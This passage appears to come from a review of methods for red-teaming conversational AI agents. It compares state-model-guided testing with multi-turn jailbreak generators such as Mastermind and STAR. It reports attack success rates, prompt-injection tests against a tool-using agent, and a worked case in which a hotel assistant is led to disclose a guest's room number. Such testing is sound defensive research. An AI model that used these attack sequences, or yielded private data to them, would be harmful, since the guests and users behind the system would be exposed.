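| Boundary tests, graph summary | 100.7 million | 4.2 | 24.0 million |
| Boundary tests, full graph guidance | 102.6 million | 8.6 | 11.9 million |
| Functional tests, no graph | 118.6 million | 8.6 | 13.8 million |

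Graph guidance had the lowest cost per fault, about 18 percent below random turns. But the number of faults varied so much between repetitions that a difference of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. The functional tests found the same number of confirmed faults without a graph, including wrong prices and a charge that the user hadn't approved. The study tested workflows, so it doesn't show whether a graph helps to find harmful replies.

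Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted the Go-Explore algorithm to security testing. Go-Explore keeps an explicit archive of the states it has reached, returns to one it has rarely visited and tries new actions from there. They tested an agent running on GPT-4o-mini with access to files, email and the web, trying to make it obey malicious instructions hidden in files.

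The researchers compared two definitions of a state. The simple one used only the names of the tools the agent had called, while the detailed one also included the user's recent messages. They tested each definition in five 90-second runs, using a different random seed for each run. The simple definition averaged 1.8 findings per run and the detailed one 4.6, but 16 of the detailed definition's 23 findings came from a single run. Its other four runs averaged 1.75, about the same as the simple definition's average.

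A tester who used only that seed would have concluded that the detailed definition was eight times better. The findings were also only alarms, and across the experiments 70 to 90 percent of alarms were false. The comparison is therefore good evidence for repeating runs but very weak evidence about state definitions. It also had no baseline without a state model.

The largest of the three studies, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), used single messages. It ran over a million tests in 18 configurations, covering harmful requests, car navigation and the control of car functions. Its program describes each message by features such as subject, politeness and spelling errors. It picks the feature combinations that came closest to causing a failure, swaps features between them, changes some at random, and has a language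 model write the new messages.

This guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all configurations. Trying every combination would have been impractical, because eight features with five values each give over 390,000 messages. At five seconds per message, testing them all would take more than 20 days.

Another version rewarded a message for being unlike earlier failures and regularly replaced messages that caused no failures. It found fewer failures but more types of failure on all five systems. The reward is somewhat like a coverage measure, but it measures the distance between messages, not between system states. Feedback clearly helped in these tests, but the results don't show whether feedback about conversation states would also help.

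### Generators without their memory or retries

Experiments that remove a generator's memory give some idea of what stored information is worth. Li and colleagues, who developed Mastermind, added its parts one at a time and attacked GPT-5 with 50 requests:

| Parts of Mastermind | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Message writer | 30% |
| Message writer and planner | 46% |
| The same, with a controller that checks replies and corrects the plan | 56% |
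| The same, with the library of stored strategies | 66% |

The library added ten percentage points, or five of the 50 requests. In a second experiment, the researchers changed only the size of the library. Success rose from about 36 percent with no stored strategies to 66 percent with all of them, a gain of 30 points. The versions without stored strategies in the two experiments differed by 20 points. They may not have revised their plans in the same way, and 50 requests leave a lot of room for chance. Memory probably helps Mastermind, but its contribution could be anywhere from small to very large.

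The choice of planner model mattered at least as much. Mastermind succeeded on about 65 percent of requests to GPT-5 with DeepSeek V3 as the planner, but on only about 30 percent with Llama 3.3 70B.

There is less evidence on branching because the experiments in the review by Li and colleagues left it out. Retries are a simple form of branching, and STAR did worse without them. But *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* explains that without retries, refusals stay in the conversation history, so the drop reflects both the loss of extra attempts and the effect of those refusals. The stricter limits Zhang and colleagues set on retries and restarts also changed several things at once.

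These experiments concern memory of the attack. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment in which a generator is given a record of the target's states and the record is then removed.

### The case for generators

An attack generator can test a model on the day it comes out because it needs no list of message types and no labels. It can also follow up on a promising reply that no tester foresaw. On models that fail often, it finds failures quickly. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reports that the target model processed an average of about 15,000 input tokens before ActorAttack got the top score, compared with 29,000 for STAR and 37,000 for X-Teaming.

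A poor state model, by contrast, can keep sending a tester back to the same state. When Bhatt and colleagues defined states without the user's messages, 96 percent of the attack attempts ended up in a single state, because the agent refused them in the same way. A program that looks for new states then has almost nothing to guide it. Adding more guidance can also make the results worse. When the researchers combined detailed states, rewards for promising behaviour and prompts aimed at particular tools, the program found nothing. With the aimed prompts alone, it had 13 findings, one of them a real attack.

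Lin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in AgentEval. If an agent's conversations are very open-ended, the graph may have so few nodes that it offers fewer places to test than the recordings do.

One reply is that published token counts understate how much generators use. STAR's figures leave out conversations that never reached the top score and all the tokens that the attacker and the judge processed. AgentEval's 11.9 million tokens per confirmed fault include discovery, unsuccessful tests, judging and the agent's own work. STAR's figures are hundreds of times lower, but the difference is almost no evidence of which method is more efficient.

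Generators can also need a lot of preparation. Mastermind needs practice attacks to fill its library, and Huang and colleagues note that training EMBER for one type of behaviour doesn't reduce the training it needs for another. A rough state model can take much less preparation, since AgentEval's discovery stage takes at most 72 turns for most agents. A tester can also correct a poor model during testing by splitting any state whose histories lead to different replies.

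Many failures may reflect only one weakness. In the Go-Explore study, an enhanced program found five real attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler programs, which ran for a minute each, together found only two attacks, but of different types. The study also ran up to 100 copies of the program with different seeds. Without a filter on the agent, about 20 copies found four types of attack, and the other 80 found more attacks but no new types.

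### The case for state models

A state model is most useful when the same tests have to be run again. AgentEval builds its test plan once and can repeat it whenever the agent's code or language model changes. When Lin and colleagues planted policy changes, the existing tests exposed most of them. If a generator writes new conversations after every update, it is hard to tell whether a different result comes from a change in the target or a change in the attack.

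Whether this saves turns depends on how long the state model stays valid. Suppose building it takes 1,000 turns and retesting after an update takes 100, while a generator needs 300 turns each time to find a failure. The state model uses fewer turns in total after the fifth update. But if every second update forces the tester to rebuild it, it needs an average of 600 turns per update, twice as many as the generator.

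A state model also helps testers find the cause of a failure. If the hotel assistant refuses after G, R and after C, R but discloses after C, G, R, the tester knows that the disclosure depends on both the claim and the general question. A developer can then test a specific correction, such as a reminder that a claim is not verification. An attack generator's transcript shows the failure but doesn't include a similar conversation that ended safely for comparison.

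The other side replies that a tester can get much of this without a state model. The tester can turn any failing conversation into a regression test and shorten it with delta debugging. Removing one message at a time also produces the safe conversations needed for comparison. A state model is more useful when there are several failures, because it can show that they all pass through the same state.

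Repeating old tests can hide failures. Huang and colleagues found that new models passed almost all the static tests for retracted answers within a year of the tests' release, although EMBER could still cause the same failure. The developers may have fixed the particular cases without fixing the weakness. AgentEval's functional tests take their expected values from the agent's earlier replies, so if the agent gave a wrong price during discovery, that price becomes the expected answer in later tests.

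A state model doesn't explain why a language model behaves as it does. It can show that a general question after a claim leads to disclosure, but not whether the training, the system prompt or a tool causes it.

### A fair trial

A fair trial would compare four methods: random sequences of message types, an attack generator, state-guided testing, and the same generator with a state model. The random baseline is necessary because any method that sends many messages will find some failures. Comparing the generator with and without the state model would isolate the model's effect.

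All four should test the same version of the system, with the same goals, message writer and judge. Mastermind's results with two different planners show that changing the language model could easily hide the effect under study. All four should also have the same access to the conversation history, including any ability to delete refusals.

The token budget should cover everything, including practice attacks, discovery, labelling, building the model and judging. A developer who expects to test many versions could also report preparation separately, but excluding it for only one method would bias the comparison in that method's favour.

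Four measures would answer most of the questions in this comparison:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Distinct confirmed failures | A person who doesn't know which method produced a conversation checks it. Two failures count as one if they have the same goal and the same shortened sequence of message types. |
| Time to first failure | The tokens spent before the first confirmed failure. A run without one counts as longer than the budget. |
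| False alarms | The share of the judge's alarms that the person rejects. |
| Reproduction rate | The share of twenty repetitions that fail again, first with the original wording and then with new wording. |

Leaving unsuccessful runs out of the second measure would favor a method that finds failures quickly on easy goals and never on hard ones. The trial should therefore report the median over all runs, which can be calculated as long as more than half of them find a failure.

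The reproduction rate matters because one successful attack may be luck. *SafeMT* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, notes that the same query can succeed in rounds 2 and 8 of a dialogue but fail in rounds 4 and 6. A safety failure that occurs in one of twenty repetitions still counts, but it makes a poor regression test.

The trial would also need many repetitions, because AgentEval's results varied widely from one repetition to the next. With that much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.8 confirmed faults would take about 170 repetitions of each method, or roughly 18 billion tokens per method at AgentEval's rate of token use. This assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and independent variation across the four agents. Detecting a difference of three faults would take only about 12 repetitions of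 each method. A small trial could therefore show a large advantage for state guidance, but it couldn't rule out a modest one.

Planted failures would make the comparison more informative, because the researchers would know how many there were to find. Some copies of the hotel assistant could disclose the number after one particular earlier message, and others only after two or four. With ten message types, a random tester needs an average of 1,000 conversations to hit a specific series of three messages and 100,000 to hit a specific series of five. If state guidance helps, its advantage should grow with the length of the series. Someone who doesn't know the methods should plant the failures before any tests exist, because placing them in the path of existing tests, as Lin and colleagues did, would favour state-guided testing. The comparison should also include a set of unmodified systems,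 because real failures may not depend on such specific sequences.

### A hybrid on the hotel assistant

Testers can also combine the two methods. A generator supplies conversations, a program builds a state model from them, and the tester returns to the parts of the state model that the generator covered too little.

Suppose a generator tries to get a room number from the hotel assistant. It holds 30 conversations and finds nothing:

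- C, R twelve times
- R, C, R ten times
- G, R six times
- C, G twice, after which it gives up because the judge's score hasn't risen

A program labels the replies and uses the latest reply as the state. The table shows how many times the generator sent each message type from each state.

| State | G | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Helpful answer | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Polite reply | 2 | 0 | 22 |
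| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The failure happens when the user sends R after a helpful answer. The table shows six tests of that combination, all with a refusal, but in all six the helpful answer followed G alone. The generator never sent R after the other route to a helpful answer, which is C followed by G. A tester using a simple coverage rule would start with the five of the twelve combinations that have no tests, and the dangerous combination is not among them.

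The tester should therefore count the routes to each state as well as the states. The recordings contain nine different openings, including the empty one, and the generator had already sent R after four of them. Sending it after the other five takes five conversations and 15 turns:

| Recorded opening | Reply to R |
|---|---|
| R | Refusal |
| C, R | Refusal |
| G, R | Refusal |
| R, C, R | Refusal |
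| C, G | Room number |

The tester then repeats both routes to "helpful answer" to confirm the difference, and splits that state in two.

For a system this small, the tester could send every three-turn sequence with little effort and would find the same failure. Using the recordings saves work when there are more message types, because the tester still needs to try R only after the recorded openings.

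The generator can now also start from the new state (C, G) and pursue other goals, such as obtaining the guest's telephone number or dates of stay. The generator supplies varied wording and unexpected replies, and the state model gives it a starting point where the assistant is already known to be weak. If the generator produces a reply that fits no existing label, the tester adds a state and checks which messages still need to be tried there.

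After each round, the tester saves the shortened failure with several wordings, along with the safe conversations G, R and C, R. When the hotel changes its language model, the tester runs all three again. If C, G, R now leads to a refusal but G, R no longer gets a helpful answer to its first question, the new version may simply refuse too much. If all three give the right replies, the generator runs again from every known state, because the failure may now occur in a sequence nobody has recorded.

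How to divide the budget between the two is an open question. The combination in the Go-Explore study failed, which is a reason to add one part at a time and to run some conversations without guidance. A tester could start by giving half of the tokens to the generator, a quarter to neglected routes and a quarter to repetitions, then adjust the shares according to which part yields new confirmed failures.
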